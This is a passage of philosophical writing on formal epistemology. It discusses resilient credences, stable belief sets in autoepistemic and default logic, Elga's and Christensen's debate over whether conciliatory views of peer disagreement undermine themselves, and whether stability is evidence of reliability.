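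Under Brian Skyrms's notion of resilience, from the 1970s, a credence is resilient if it would change little given any of a chosen range of further facts. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Adams should have credence 0.5 that each will land heads on the next toss. No record of earlier tosses would change her credence for the fair coin, so it is highly resilient, but learning the result of a single earlier toss of the other coin would move her credence to 0 or 1. Leitgeb's theory would give her no belief about how either coin will land, since 0.5 is not above one half. Resilience therefore distinguishes two cases that his rule treats alike, but a belief with a resilient credence can still be lost if a small change takes its probability below the threshold.

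Both notions depend on the agent's current conditional credences. If Adams is wrong about how strongly a clear scan counts against an embolism, she may also be wrong about which of her beliefs would survive that result.

### Belief sets that reflection leaves unchanged

An agent might change its beliefs just by noticing what they are. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described the sets of beliefs for which this process has finished. A belief set T is stable in his sense if it meets three conditions:

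- T contains everything that follows from its sentences.
- If p is in T, then Bp is in T.
- If p is not in T, then ¬Bp is in T.

The last two are positive and negative introspection. Any agent with such a belief set takes itself to be infallible, for the same reason a KD45 agent does.

The computer scientist Robert C. Moore, who is not the Moore of Moore's paradox, used these sets in his autoepistemic logic of the mid-1980s, a logic for agents that draw conclusions from what they do and do not believe. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter’s Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, give the example of a customs database that records the nationality only of passengers who are not American. If a passenger has no recorded nationality, the system concludes that he is American. It must withdraw this conclusion if someone later records that he is French, so a set that is stable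 under reflection can still change with new information.

An agent's beliefs should also have some basis in its premises. Moore's test for this has three steps:

1. Start with a candidate set of beliefs, and work out what the agent believes and does not believe if it has that set.
2. Taking those facts about its beliefs as given, find all the possible situations in which its premises are true.
3. See whether these are exactly the situations that the candidate set leaves open. If so, the set is an "expansion" of the premises.

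The table shows what happens with two simple premises.

| The agent's only premise | If it starts with no opinion on p | If it starts by believing p |
|---|---|---|
| If I believe p, then p is true. | It still has no opinion. | It still believes p. |
| If I do not believe p, then p is true. | It comes to believe p. | It loses the belief. |

The first premise has two expansions. If the agent has no opinion on p, the premise is true whether or not p is true, so the agent learns nothing about p from it. If the agent believes p, the premise implies p, so the agent keeps the belief. Suppose p is "the patient has an embolism". The agent could then stably believe that the patient has an embolism without any evidence about the patient.

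The second premise has no expansion. An agent with no opinion would have to adopt the belief, and would then lose its only reason for it. Like an agent that takes itself to be an anti-expert, it has no stable state of belief. Denecker and colleagues compare the second premise to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and the first to "This sentence is true", which one can consistently regard as either true or false.

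They object that Moore's test is too weak if the premise is meant as a rule of inference. A rule that permits an agent to infer p once it has established p cannot establish anything. They prefer the approach of Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), in which the agent has to build up its positive beliefs from its premises and cannot assume a belief in order to derive it. Under this approach, the first premise allows only the state in which the agent has no opinion. This seems right for an agent that wants its beliefs to be true, since a belief supported only by itself would be just as stable if it were false.

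### Rules that undermine themselves

A rule for forming beliefs can also be unstable, if following it gives someone a reason to give it up. The best-known example concerns disagreement between peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at interpreting it (Feldman and Warfield 2010, *Disagreement*). On a conciliatory view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees with her should move towards the peer's opinion. But some excellent philosophers reject conciliatory views, so it seems that anyone who holds one should become less confident of it.

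In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga argues that this makes conciliatory views incoherent. Let M be a person's complete method for responding to evidence, including disagreement, and let N be a rival method.

1. Suppose that, after some evidence, M requires her to stop using M and use N.
2. M and N require different responses to the evidence she gets next.
3. So M requires both its own response and, indirectly, the response that N requires.
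4. She cannot give both responses, so M is incoherent.

Elga adapts Lewis's magazine example. Suppose *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow the advice of a rival magazine, which is to buy only toaster Y. Nobody could follow all of this advice.

Elga concludes that people should be conciliatory about most subjects but not about disagreement itself. He holds that every fundamental rule, meaning one whose use no other rule governs, must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness", so this exception is not special pleading. *Consumer Reports* could rank itself first among consumer magazines every year without favouritism, because its editors could not consistently recommend a magazine that contradicted their other advice.

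The exemption does not show that the rule is good. Elga points out that a completely stubborn view, on which disagreement never matters, also avoids undermining itself. So does the "right-reasons" view, on which people should believe whatever their original evidence supports, regardless of who disagrees.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, replies that a conciliatory view is not inconsistent on its own, because a person could become less confident in it and still follow it. The inconsistency arises only if doubts about a rule should also change how far she follows it. Christensen admits that this assumption is hard for him to reject, because conciliatory views depend on a similar idea, that a person should move towards a peer's opinion because her own may not have been the rational response to the evidence.

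He also argues that Elga's objection would rule out far too much. Suppose someone thinks about a complex question for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them cleverer than she is, have independently studied it at length and all reached the opposite answer. Surely she should become less confident. But the principle that one should lose confidence in such cases can also undermine itself, when the question is whether to follow that principle.

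Christensen finds Elga's exemption unsatisfying for a related reason. A philosopher who remained certain of the exemption while respected colleagues rejected it would have to think she was unusually reliable on this subject or had been lucky, and she has no good reason to think either. Christensen prefers to say that two ideals conflict. People should respect evidence of their own errors, and their beliefs should fit their opinions about what their evidence supports. When they have good evidence against a correct rule, they may have to fall short of one ideal.

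One could instead look for a level of confidence at which the rule no longer undermines itself. In Christensen's example, Connie has credence 0.99 in a conciliatory view, and her peer Steadman is equally confident of a steadfast view, on which she should keep her original opinion. Following her own view, she moves to 0.5. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 0.99, so she moves to about 0.75. She is now more confident in conciliation, so she moves back to about 0.62, and so on.

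The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that this process can come to rest. To simplify, suppose that the steadfast view recommends credence 1 and the conciliatory view 0.5. If c is her credence in the conciliatory view, and she weights each recommendation by her credence in the view that makes it, then

c = 0.5c + 1(1 − c),

which gives c = 2/3. Christensen objects that the weighting works backwards. The more likely Connie thinks it is that the conciliatory view is correct, the more weight she gives to the recommendation to doubt it. The figure of 2/3 is stable, but that does not make it reasonable.

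Bryan Frances suggests another way out, which is to follow the conciliatory rule without believing it is exactly right, because it is at least closer to the truth than its rivals. Christensen answers that defenders of steadfast views would also dispute that it is closer to the truth. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* develops a similar objection that most proposed solutions do not answer, and *No Hope for Conciliationism* argues that conciliationism will probably never stop undermining itself.

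I think Elga is right that nobody can fully trust a rule and also accept its advice to replace it. But this is as much a reason to give up the rule as to exempt it from doubt. Someone who exempts it would still need another reason to think the rule is a good guide to the truth.

### Whether stability is evidence of reliability

Stability is evidence that a method is reliable only if reliable methods are more likely to be stable than unreliable ones. Suppose that half of the methods Adams might use are reliable, that all the reliable ones recommend themselves, and that 80 per cent of the unreliable ones do too. If she learns that a method recommends itself, her credence that it is reliable should rise from 0.50 to 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. If she learns that it does not, her credence should fall to 0. If every unreliable method recommended itself as well, learning that a method did so should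 leave her credence at 0.50.

Evidence that a belief has survived a test can support it much more strongly than evidence that it is stable. Adams could work out from her credences alone that "not lupus" was stable, and this gave her no reason to raise her credence above 0.75. Suppose she then orders a blood test that is negative for 10 per cent of patients with lupus and 90 per cent of patients without it. If the result is negative, her credence that he does not have lupus should rise to 0.675/0.70, or about 0.96. The negative result supports her belief because the test would probably have been positive if he had lupus.
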